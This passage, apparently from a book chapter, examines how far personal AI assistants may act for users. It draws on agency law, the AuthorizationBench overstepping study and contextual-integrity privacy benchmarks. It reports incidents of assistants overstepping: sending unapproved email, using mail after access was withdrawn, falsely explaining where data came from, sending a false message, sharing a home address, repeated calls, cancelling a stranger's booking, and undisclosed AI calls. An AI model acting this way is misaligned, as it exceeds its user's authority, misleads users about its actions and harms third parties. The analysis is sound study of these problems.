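The assistant in the last example may ring a neighbour or request a welfare check because its user agreed to both in advance. The actions a user has authorised are the assistant's scope of authority, which is nearly always smaller than what the assistant is technically able to do. An assistant that can find a flight confirmation in the user's mail can usually open their medical results too.

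### Access and authority

Permission settings control what an assistant can access, and those in Meta's Muse agent are fairly detailed. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can allow reading without writing and can limit a permission to a particular task or service. A separate system called Sentinel then allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it, or sends it to the user for approval.

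Settings like these still leave much of the scope undefined. A user who lets the assistant edit their calendar so that it can add dentist appointments has also let it decline a wedding invitation. The assistant has to work out the rest from what the user says, and ordinary language is much vaguer than a permission menu. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with conventional software, whose designers set exact limits on what each user may do. An agent told to "sort out my inbox" has to work out those limits itself.

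### What an agent may reasonably understand

People who act for others face the same problem, and the law has a test for whether they went too far. In the United States, the standard summary of this law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and legal scholars. It isn't a statute, but courts often follow it. The person who delegates is the principal, and the person who acts for them is the agent.

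An agent has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to do it. This covers whatever the principal asked for or implied, along with steps necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. An agent asked to book a restaurant table can therefore give the restaurant a name and phone number, even if the principal mentioned neither.

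The belief has to rest on the principal's words or conduct, so an agent who merely thinks an action would be useful has no authority to take it. The belief also has to be reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the phrase means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand it to mean.

Authorisation depends on what the agent can reasonably believe the user wants when it decides how to act. This timing matters a great deal for assistants that start work on their own. Suppose a user tells the assistant in September to book the cheapest train whenever a client meeting appears in the calendar. In November the user breaks a leg, and the cheapest train to the next meeting involves two changes. The user hasn't withdrawn the instruction, but an assistant that knows about the leg can no longer reasonably believe that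 they want that ticket.

Incidental steps are harder to judge when they involve a security check. Suppose a user asks the assistant to cancel two event bookings, and the booking site emails a login code that the assistant can read. Using the code is arguably incidental, since the user would have had to do the same, and a secretary with access to the mailbox would use it without hesitating. But the site sends the code to confirm that the account holder is signing in, and a user who connected their mail to get newsletter summaries may not have realised that they were also giving the assistant access to every account that sends codes there. Using the code seems reasonable if the user asked for this cancellation and knows that the assistant signs in this way. If the assistant has only noticed that the events clash with a meeting, the user hasn't asked for anything that requires signing in, so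 the assistant should ask first.

### Differences from a human agent

The Restatement's commentary describes a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. Actual authority is therefore useful here as a standard of good behaviour, but doesn't settle who would be legally responsible for what an assistant does.

The comparison also fails in a more practical way. A human agent who oversteps may owe compensation or lose their job, which gives them a reason to check first. An assistant has no money or career to lose, so the harm falls on the user, anyone else affected, or perhaps the company that made the assistant.

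A secretary who has worked for someone for five years knows that "clear my Friday" doesn't include the hospital appointment. A language model has only its training and the context that the harness gives it, and that context may not include a limit the user set weeks ago. People also tend to give human agents less access than they give AI assistants. A homeowner gives an estate agent the house keys but not their email password, while many users connect an entire mailbox to an assistant because it takes one click.

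A court can ask a human agent what they believed and test the answer against other evidence, but a model can produce a fluent explanation of its own conduct that is false. The legal test is mostly objective, though, so developers can ask what a reasonable person with the same instructions and information would have understood, without deciding whether a language model believes anything.

### How often agents overstep

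Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure whether agents stay within their authority when nothing prevents them from exceeding it. They started with 44 real cases of overstepping from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research. For each case they wrote a contract that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that would go beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum, but posting there from the user's account would be overstepping.

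They then made 242 further tasks by changing the setting of a case, the stakes, or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286. Some of these pressures are malicious, such as a planted instruction or a forged approval. Most are ordinary, and several will be familiar to anyone who runs a heartbeat:

- An old instruction still seems to apply although circumstances have changed.
- Something urgent but unrelated sits beside the material the agent is working on.
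- The agent has so much to read that it loses track of a limit it saw early on.
- Someone without authority makes an extra step sound caring or expected.

The agents worked in a simulated environment where they could take either the permitted route or the forbidden action. They could also ask a simulated user, who answered questions and refused to allow any forbidden action but never volunteered a warning. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the results. A person checked 100 runs without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it in 97 about whether the agent had overstepped.

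Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Agents overstepped about as often in the runs they completed (19.1%). The rate also varied by harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol overstepping in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

| Comparison | Runs with overstepping | Runs with overstepping |
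|---|---:|---:|
| Pressure on the agent (87 matched pairs of tasks) | Ordinary: 23.5% | Malicious: 17.6% |
| Effect of the forbidden action (91 matched pairs of tasks) | No direct harm: 20.8% | Direct harm: 17.9% |
| Reasoning effort (all runs) | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
| Question to the user before finishing (all runs) | None: 21.6% | At least one: 14.0% |

The difference between ordinary and malicious pressure is statistically significant, and its direction is the same for all four models. One plausible explanation is that developers train models to distrust planted instructions, whereas an old note from the user looks legitimate. Defences against attackers will therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. The difference between harmful and harmless actions could easily be due to chance.

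Greater reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate of overstepping because its effects on different models cancelled out. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. More reasoning can help an agent notice a limit or find a reason to exceed it.

Agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, effort and type of task. Asking may not be the cause, since the limit may have been clearer in those runs or the agent may already have been proceeding carefully. The simulated user also replied every time and knew exactly what it wanted, unlike most people. Timing matters too, since in 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked a question and overstepped, it asked its first question only after the first forbidden action.

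Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. But they built every task from a known failure and added something to encourage overstepping, so the rate for ordinary errands is probably lower. However, the judge counted only the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so it may have missed other oversteps. Each run also lasted at most five minutes and began with an explicit instruction, whereas a heartbeat gives the model much less guidance. Nobody has yet run these tests on an assistant that operates for several weeks and wakes itself.

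Repetition adds to the risk, because an assistant that does a chore correctly once may exceed its authority the next time. When Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, the agent overstepped in at least one run for 24.3% of the combinations of agent and task.

Careful judges can disagree about where the limit lies. In one task, the user asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent also included the venue, city and ticket tier, and added a short memo. The human checker thought this went beyond the request, while the AI judge considered the additions harmless context. Under the Restatement's test, the answer depends on what the user was trying to achieve. A booking agent can do little with a date without a venue, so including the venue was probably incidental to the request, but the ticket tier is harder to justify.

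### Instinct and the mail it kept

Instinct, an invitation-only assistant from the start-up Spear Street Technology, can manage its users' email and book their travel. In August 2026, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said that it had sent an "innocuous" email on her behalf, according to *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), a post on the small blog The AI Downside. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* also reports that the assistant sent an email without a user's prior consent.

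Another user, Claire Vo, withdrew Instinct's access to her Google account, but the assistant kept using her mail. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, the agent was acting on email data it had retained, and nobody has confirmed that it still had access to the account. In agency law, actual authority ends once the agent has notice that the principal has withdrawn it. Vo's decision should therefore have ended Instinct's authority to use her mail, including the stored copies, but the setting she changed only stopped it from fetching more. A user who disconnects an account probably expects the assistant to stop using the mail it has stored as well, so it should do so immediately, or at least ask whether to delete the data.

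### Muse and the idea for a column

The best-known dispute over Muse's access concerns Jason Aten, a technology columnist for *Inc.* magazine. On 19 September 2026, eleven days after the launch, Muse sent him a notification suggesting a column. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, the idea came from a text conversation about new iPhones between Aten and his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles. Muse also mentioned a message from Aten's editor about a Monday deadline. Aten says he never let Muse read his messages and remembers explicitly choosing not to.

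When Aten asked Muse how it knew, it replied that it had seen notifications on his Mac. Aten didn't believe this, because he found a record on the computer showing that Muse had synced his Messages database as far as row 187,462. That suggests access to far more than a few notifications, but the number is a row position, not a count of the messages Muse copied, and Aten wasn't sure how many messages it represented.

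Meta denies that Muse read the messages without permission. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a user must turn on both Full Disk Access, a Mac system setting, and Muse's Messages connector before Muse can read messages. Another Meta executive, David Singleton, said that even a bug in Muse couldn't bypass these protections, and that what Muse had said about notifications was wrong (NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*). Aten maintains that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse wasn't in the list of apps that could have it (Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*).

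An independent test gives Meta some support. The developer Manton Reece wrote code to read the same database from his own Mac app, and the operating system blocked it. When he tried to go through another program that might have access, a prompt appeared that Aten would surely have noticed (Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*). This makes secret access unlikely, but Reece was testing his own computer and couldn't reconstruct what happened on Aten's. Aten may have given permission and forgotten, a confusing screen may have misled him, or there may have been a fault nobody has found.

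If Aten did once turn on both settings, Muse had access to his messages, but not necessarily the authority to use it. Muse had told him it could help him come up with article ideas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*. An assistant with that task and permission to read his messages might reasonably look there for ideas. But if he had also told it to leave his messages alone, that refusal would outweigh anything it could infer from his general wish for ideas. When a forgotten permission conflicts with a recent refusal, an assistant should raise the conflict with its user before acting.

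Aten and Meta do agree that Muse gave a false account of where it got the information. A user who wants to know what an assistant has read therefore needs a log that the model didn't write.

### Delegation envelopes

A delegation envelope is a set of actions that a user or organisation approves in advance, so that the agent needn't ask about each one. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) define it with four conditions. The action must fit the task, rest on acceptable evidence, follow an allowed procedure, and fall within the agent's authority. If all four hold, the agent may act. In a borderline case it must ask, and outside the envelope it must refer the decision to someone else or do nothing.

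One example is an agent that rebooks an employee's travel after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same, and the extra fare is below a cap. It has to use the current travel policy and seat information less than 15 minutes old. Within those limits it can hold a fare and draft a message to the traveller, but it can't buy a ticket.

An agent often can't be certain that the conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb also give a version with probabilities. Let R be the severity of the action and α(R) the confidence it requires, which never falls as severity rises. The agent may act when

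P(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)

For the cancelled flight, suppose for illustration that the assistant needs a confidence of 0.7 to hold a replacement seat free of charge and 0.9 to buy a ticket. If it is 95% sure of each of the four conditions and its doubts are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, so it may hold the seat but not buy the ticket. If it instead checked each condition separately against 0.9, all four would pass and it would buy a ticket it shouldn't. The probability that all four hold could be as high as 0.95 if the doubts overlap, and would be 0.80 in the worst case.

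Unlike L / (L + G), the threshold for interrupting, this threshold doesn't depend on the user's gain. A large enough gain could justify interrupting on a small probability. In the envelope, severity alone sets the required confidence, so an unusually good fare doesn't lower the confidence an assistant needs to buy a ticket. Changing a password would need very high confidence, because it can lock the user out of their own account. Muse changed a password without permission in a test before its launch, according to two unnamed people in The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*.

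Actions that are acceptable one at a time can still be unacceptable together. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a company that lets an employee draft or approve payments, but never do both for the same payment. A proactive assistant could similarly make ten $40 purchases in one night, each under a $50 limit. The user's authorisation therefore needs conditions on the whole sequence of actions, such as a limit on total spending per night or a rule against cancelling a booking until its replacement is confirmed.

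Armesto and Kolb haven't tested the idea, and they give no method for scoring severity or choosing α. The probabilities may be badly calibrated, as they often are when a model decides whether to interrupt. Companies usually have a written travel policy to start from, but hardly any households do. One useful check Armesto and Kolb suggest is to reword the instructions slightly and see whether the envelope changes. If "book me something similar" permits a purchase and "find me something similar and book it" doesn't, the assistant has no dependable limit.

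They also predict that extra reasoning will help little when the task or the authority to do it is unclear, because the model doesn't have the missing information. Results on AuthorizationBench stayed flat as reasoning effort increased, which fits that prediction, although Zhang and colleagues weren't testing it.

### Deleting only worthless emails

Zhang and colleagues begin with an example in which Emily asks an agent to suggest what she could archive or delete from her work inbox. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few emails. Emily checks and finds that the threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were promotions. Zhang and colleagues argue that the agent still did something wrong, because it made a decision that Emily had kept for herself and gave her a reason to trust it less.

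The opposing view is that only outcomes matter. Emily lost nothing, her inbox is tidier, and she would probably have approved every deletion, so on this view it is hard to say whom the agent has wronged. An assistant that strictly respects its user's authority by asking about every advertisement also wastes time the user wanted to save.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body that monitors AI incidents, classes the Instinct reports as a hazard in *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026). A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm, and the OECD chose this label because nobody had confirmed any harm. The AI Incident Database lists Vo and her privacy as allegedly harmed.

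But an outcome the agent couldn't have known in advance is a poor guide to whether its decision was good. Suppose an agent deletes 50 emails a week that it judges worthless, and one in 500 of them turns out to matter. It will destroy about five important emails a year, although in most weeks it will do no damage. Someone who cares only about outcomes should object to that habit if the losses outweigh the time saved, even in a week when every deleted email was junk. They should also count the time Emily now spends checking on the agent.

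The two views reach different conclusions only if the agent never makes a mistake, can undo every deletion, and never worries Emily. Even then, she would have the same complaint as the man whose neighbour took his car without asking. Someone who judges actions by their outcomes can reply that such complaints come from ordinary life, where people who take cars without asking sometimes damage them. The complaint seems real, but it is minor. No present assistant meets those conditions, so both views support leaving the emails where they are.

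Both also support counting harmless oversteps when developers test an assistant. In AuthorizationBench, 36.6% of the runs with overstepping came from tasks in which the forbidden action did no direct harm. A test that measured only damage would have missed these runs, including those in which the agent avoided harm only by luck.

The disagreement matters in practice when overstepping would do good. Suppose an assistant with permission only to read mail and report on it learns at 23:50 that a payment to a fraudster will leave the user's account at midnight. The user is asleep and doesn't answer a call. The assistant can cancel the payment, and the user could easily send it again in the morning. Someone who cares only about outcomes would cancel it. Someone who strictly requires authority would let the money go, which seems wrong when waiting would do serious harm and the user can reverse the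 cancellation. The German rules on acting without instructions would also favour cancelling, provided the assistant told the user as soon as possible, but they wouldn't allow it to move the rest of the user's savings to another bank.

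## People who never agreed to deal with the assistant

A third party is a person affected by the assistant who is not its user. Some third parties exchange messages with the assistant, while others never learn that it exists. A user who lets an assistant cancel a payment is risking their own money, but they have no right to let it waste a stranger's evening or give up a stranger's place in a queue, because those belong to the stranger.

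Nobody can get consent in advance for every effect they have on others. Anyone may ring a shop without asking first, because the shop has published its number and expects calls about its goods during opening hours. An assistant needs this kind of invitation, or a good reason to act without one, and its user's permission is neither.

### The keyboard sale

Muse tried to sell a keyboard that Matt Robb had listed for 15 Canadian dollars, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. Robb gave Muse his building's address as the pickup location and asked it to handle enquiries. Muse asked whether to allow messages once or always, and he chose "Allow Always", the Czech site SMARTmania reports in *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* (2026).

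Muse bargained with a buyer, accepted a low offer and sent him the address. The buyer said he would come between 8 and 10 that night. The times of what followed come from Muse's summary to Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages, but Robb was out. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied, "Yep I'm here!" At 9:38 the buyer left, upset, and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and only then told Robb what had happened. Robb told it to check with him before agreeing to any pickup.

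Meta's David Singleton first replied that the company had investigated similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly (Sood, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, 2026). After reviewing Robb's case, he said there had been "no breach of privacy controls" (EconoTimes, *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, 2026). Robb reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. Robb says Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer.

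Robb and Meta therefore agree on which permission he gave, but not on whether it was enough. Robb thought it covered answering questions, and expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or inviting anyone to his home. Arntz (2026) warns in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit the user to a meeting. Robb's reading seems more natural, since answering "Is it still available?" doesn't commit a seller to a sale. But the screenshots don't show why Muse accepted the offer, so they can't settle the matter.

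This dispute concerns only what Muse owed Robb. Even if Robb had knowingly approved every step, a false message would still have left the buyer waiting outside for a man who wasn't there. Robb could waive his own privacy, but not the buyer's claim to a truthful answer. Robb and the buyer later cleared up the misunderstanding, and the buyer came back and bought something else.

### A courier and a waiting list

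Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant in Bengaluru, asked Faff, an assistant service on WhatsApp, to book a courier. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, the courier then asked him to stop the AI calls: "It’s calling me every single minute, and I can’t do my work." The errand led to bookings on three platforms and a delayed refund, and Sanjeed had to escalate the matter to stop the calls.

Couriers expect calls from customers, so a single call about the parcel would have been fine. These calls were wrong because there were so many. The courier could also do little to stop them. Silencing his phone could have meant missing calls from other customers, and he had no access to Faff's settings, so he had to appeal to Sanjeed.

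In the second case, a Melbourne man named Andrew used OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude to book gym classes. He was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether the assistant could move him up. According to an ABC News report relayed by Business Today, it cancelled the place of the stranger at the front of the list, which Andrew hadn't asked it to do, and he moved up to third. When he told the assistant to restore the person's place, it replied that it couldn't.

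ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, treats the incident as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent reaches its objective by a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intention. That describes how the assistant failed Andrew. But the other person would have lost just as much if Andrew had wanted them removed, even though the action would then have matched his intention.

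An assistant can also harm people whom neither it nor its user can identify. Mia Sato, a reporter for The Verge, asked Muse to put ten listings from The RealReal, a resale site, into a shopping cart, although she didn't intend to buy them. The site holds items in a cart for 20 minutes, but Muse kept adding them again when the holds expired, so other shoppers couldn't buy them for hours (EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026)).

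A 20-minute hold on an item works well when shoppers lose interest in renewing it, and couriers can safely give out their numbers when customers feel awkward about calling a third time. Neither practice needed a firm limit because people got bored or embarrassed and stopped, but an assistant can repeat the same act for hours. Developers therefore have to ask both whether the user could properly do something by hand and whether it would still be acceptable if someone did it a hundred times.

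### Information and the setting it came from

Robb had given Muse his address as a pickup location, and some buyer would eventually need it. Contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, explains how sharing it could still be wrong. The theory holds that information carries the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *Say Something Else* (2026) summarises privacy on this view as depending on whether information moves in a way that suits that setting, rather than on secrecy or control. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness to get treatment. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, that breaks the norm even if the employer never repeats it.

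*PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five features that matter: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition on which the information is shared). A change in any of them can make an acceptable disclosure unacceptable.

| Feature | Ordinary sale | Robb's sale |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The seller | Muse, writing from Robb's account |
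| Recipient | A buyer who has agreed to collect the item | A buyer who had agreed to collect the item |
| Subject | The seller | Robb |
| Type of information | Home address | Home address |
| Condition of sharing | The seller has accepted the offer and expects a visit | Muse had accepted the offer, and Robb expected nobody |

The change of sender needn't have mattered, since a human assistant could properly have sent the address once Robb had agreed to the visit. The main fault was in the condition for sending it. The assistant should release the address only when the seller has agreed to a particular visit. Removing addresses from every message would be the wrong fix, because buyers couldn't collect anything.

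*Say Something Else* adds that an agent should work out how much information is enough for the purpose. During the bargaining, the buyer needed to know only the neighbourhood to judge whether the trip was worthwhile.

Sharing is harder to judge when the information is about someone other than the user. In a post reviewed by Reuters, a Meta employee said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she hadn't given it access to other apps. Meta says Muse can reach other apps only with explicit permission (The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*). Even if the employee had given permission, her sister hadn't agreed to let Muse read the message. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told the Associated Press, in a story the Los Angeles Times carried, that an agent that reads a user's texts also reads what friends and family wrote.

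Not every such reading violates contextual integrity. People have long accepted that mail programs scan messages for spam, and a reminder shown only to the user doesn't reveal her sister's message to anyone else. But if the assistant tells a colleague that the user can't meet on Thursday because her sister is in hospital, both the recipient and the condition under which the information was shared have changed. The user's permission to manage her diary doesn't cover disclosing her sister's health, and the assistant would only need to tell the colleague that she can't make Thursday.

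The theory works best where people already agree on the norms. People have had centuries to develop norms for doctors but only a few months for assistants that read a friend's messages. The theory also covers only information, so it can't explain what was wrong with the calls to the courier or the cancelled gym place.

### Testing whether models respect the setting

CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, tests whether a model that remembers a great deal about a user shares only what suits the task. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains that the benchmark gives the model about 100 or more facts about each invented user, on matters such as health, money and relationships, and labels facts as necessary or inappropriate to share for each task. In a loan application, for example, the user's income is necessary and their medical history is inappropriate.

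*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports violation rates of up to 69% for leading models. That is the worst result among models available in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Small risks also add up. *It Takes Two* (2026) ran a small Qwen model through a growing series of these tasks and counted a fact as leaked if the model had ever shared it inappropriately. After 48 tasks, the model had leaked about 26% of the facts. A leak rate of 0.6% per task would produce that total if each fact faced the same independent risk every time. An assistant that writes to a few outsiders each day would complete 48 such tasks within weeks. A new training method kept the figure below 5% on this test.

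Assistants that serve several people must also keep each user's information from the others. *PiSAs* (2026) tested such systems and found that good design helped, but even the best models couldn't reliably filter out inappropriate content or restrict information to the people entitled to it. A couple's shared assistant might, for example, tell one partner about the other's job interview.

### Assistants that phone businesses

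In November 2026, Meta began letting paying subscribers use its Muse assistant to phone businesses in the United States. The user describes the errand, and Muse finds the number, chooses which details to give, works through the phone menus and waits on hold, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*.

People who answer a call from an assistant may not know that it is an AI. In October, Matt Schlicht, a Meta employee, shared a recreation of a call that his Muse assistant had made to a Volvo dealership. Muse said it was calling on his behalf and transcribing the call, but it didn't explicitly say that it was an AI (Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026)). The call took place before the public release, and Meta had promised "proper disclosures" for that release, so the example doesn't show what Muse tells businesses now.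 Users may also not know whether the AI or a person is talking. According to a 404 Media report cited in Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse says it’s AI*, trained people could take over some of the test calls, and testers didn't always know beforehand.

Whether an assistant must identify itself depends partly on where it calls. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design conversational AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the federal law on robocalls. But that law protects homes and mobile phones much more than a shop's landline.

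An assistant should say at the start of a call that it is an AI and whom it is calling for, even if the law doesn't require it. A receptionist may want to speak more carefully to software that is transcribing the call, and needs to know whether the caller can make decisions. Most people who hear only "I'm calling on behalf of Matt" would think they were talking to a human assistant, even if the statement is true.

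The main argument against disclosure is that it may lead businesses to hang up. Many already hang up on Muse, Tom's Guide reports, and more might if it always announced itself. For some users this would only be inconvenient, but others can't easily use a phone. In *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, Loosemore (2026) asks whether a service might have to accept such calls as a "reasonable adjustment", a change that British equality law requires for a disabled person. That could justify making businesses take the calls, but it doesn't justify hiding that the caller is an AI. American businesses already have to treat relay calls, in which an operator speaks for a deaf caller, like any other call, and the operators don't pretend to be the customer.

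The calls also save the user time but take up staff time at the business. Schlicht's agent waited on hold for 15 minutes, and he says it makes several calls like this every day. Someone who had to wait on hold themselves would make fewer. If a user has an agent get quotes from ten garages and each call takes four minutes of staff time, the garages spend 40 minutes in total and at most one gets the job. Loosemore thinks agents could vastly increase demand on phone lines.

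Some calls will still benefit both sides, because the garage gains a customer and the assistant has the dates and registration number ready. To reduce the number of calls that don't, the assistant should try the website first and call only businesses that the user would seriously consider.

A business should be free to end the call, object to the transcript, ask to speak to the user, or refuse further calls from AI. The assistant should then tell its user, and not redial from another number or pretend to be human. But a refusal given to one user's assistant won't stop another user's assistant from calling. Muse has more than 10 million accounts, so a restaurant could be refusing the same software every day. Meta could solve this with a shared list of businesses that don't want AI calls, but the list might shut out customers who depend on the assistant. A business that joins the list should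 offer those customers another way to book.

### Checks that protect other people

The assistant should time its calls and messages by the recipient's local time, not the user's. The legal calling hours discussed earlier are a reasonable default for individuals, and opening hours are a better guide for businesses. If a flight is cancelled at 02:40, the assistant can draft the email to the two people at the other company straight away and, if the user has authorised it, send it at 08:00 the recipients' time.

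An assistant needs a cap on how often it contacts each person, counted across every channel and all of the user's agents. For a courier with a parcel on the way, the cap might be two calls ten minutes apart and then one text. If the courier says "stop", the assistant should stop calling immediately, without the user stepping in. The assistant also needs a limit on how many new people it may write to without approval, because a cap per person doesn't limit how many people it contacts. Chris Boyd's agent, for example, messaged random contacts as well as his wife.

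An assistant writing in the user's name should state as fact only what it has good reason to believe. Before telling the buyer "Yep I'm here!", Muse needed confirmation from Robb, or at least a phone location showing that he was at home. Without either, it could have written that it was Robb's assistant, couldn't reach him, and didn't want the buyer to wait. SMARTmania reports that Robb has suggested labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse". The label would have given the buyer a reason to doubt the message, but neither a label nor the user's approval makes a false message true. If a seller tells the assistant to invent a rival bid of $50, the assistant still deceives the buyer.

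Before giving out a home address, the assistant should get the user's approval for that recipient and that visit. ASD recommends that a human review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may involve other users. Andrew might well have refused if the assistant had asked him first, but his approval would not have been enough to take someone else's place in the class. Only that person, or the gym under its own rules, could give it up. The assistant could have looked for another class or watched for a cancellation, and otherwise it should have told Andrew that he was still fourth.

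## Asking first and the cost of asking

In an approval request, an assistant asks the user for permission before it takes a specific action. One such request would have kept Matt Robb's address from a buyer he wasn't expecting. Asking whenever the assistant is unsure of its authority is less safe than it looks, because each request interrupts the user, even if it seems to take only a moment, and people who get a lot of requests stop reading them.

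### Permission and missing facts

An assistant may ask because it lacks permission, as in "May I permanently delete this file?", or because it lacks a fact, as in "Which of the two files with this name do you mean?" In the second case, the user may already have agreed to everything else. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates the two cases because they need different fixes.

An assistant can often find a missing fact in the calendar or an old message. If it can't, it may be able to make a sensible guess, as long as the user can easily correct it. But only the user can give permission. An assistant can pick a window or an aisle seat for a user who hasn't stated a preference, but it must not buy a new $180 ticket unless the user has said it may, except in the rare emergencies discussed earlier.

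Questions that ask for both permission and a choice can produce useless answers. Pochampally had models carry out simulated tasks and answered every question they asked with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The models took the action after 117 of the 120 questions that only asked for permission. They took it only 65% of the time when the question had offered an alternative, and 33% of the time when it had asked about timing. "Yes" doesn't answer a question like "Shall I book the 16:10, or would you rather go tomorrow?" A good approval request names one action and its price, so that the user can answer in one word.

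### What makes an action worth asking about

Whether an assistant should ask first depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do, how easily the user could undo it, and whether other people will see the result.

The thresholds calculated earlier depend heavily on whether the action can be undone. In the rebooking example, where a mistake lost 60 points, the assistant had to be about 92% sure before acting without asking. Permanently deleting the wrong email might do as much harm. If the assistant only archives the email, the user can move it back, so the loss might be 3 points. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold falls to about 17%. An assistant that is 80% sure should therefore archive the email without asking, but should ask before deleting it.

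High stakes also raise the loss from a wrong action, but they don't always mean the assistant should ask first. Which version of an essay to hand in matters a great deal to a student, but an assistant that only recommends one leaves the decision to the student. Whether other people see an action matters partly because it limits what the user can undo. A user can delete a calendar entry but can't take back a message that a colleague has read. Actions that others see also put the user's reputation at risk and can affect the recipient's interests.

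OpenAI uses similar criteria. Its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. The examples include sending an invitation, making a purchase and editing a file, but an assistant that asked about every edit would interrupt the user very often.

Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a better use of the user's attention. A tester's dot noticed that the tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the tester approved. The dot needed to ask only before sending the invoice, since the draft was private and easy to discard but sending it meant asking a client for money.

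### Regret without an error

Users can regret handing over a task even when the assistant does it well. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer-science undergraduates used OpenClaw for five tasks with invented documents. After each task, they wrote comments and rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
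| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students objected to this in their comments and 18 wanted a preview, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that the user is unhappy because the agent did something they would not have authorised, even though the agent did it competently.

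The agent may not have exceeded its authority, though. The task was to write and send the email. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it but still wanted a guardrail against "final actions". Under the Restatement's test, an explicit instruction to send an email gives the agent authority to send it. The students' complaint makes more sense if it is about the content. Someone who says "write to my professor and send it" hasn't approved the wording, because it hasn't been written yet. A preview that shows the recipient and the full text lets the user approve both at once.

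The submission check had the highest stakes of the five tasks, but the students felt little need for the agent to ask first, because the agent only identified a file and they could check the file themselves. High stakes alone don't seem to make people want to be consulted. The email was irreversible and another person would see it, and the study doesn't show which of these the students minded more. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so some of the distrust may reflect its quality. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, which may also have affected the results.

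Eight students were also surprised to find that OpenClaw had saved the schedule as a file in their folder. Asking first would have wasted time. The agent only needed to mention the file in its reply.

### How well models decide when to ask

DelegationBench, which appeared in October 2026, tests this decision with 156 short invented scenarios. Each contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ten models judged every scenario five times, and Pochampally compared their choices with the majority view of three computer-science students.

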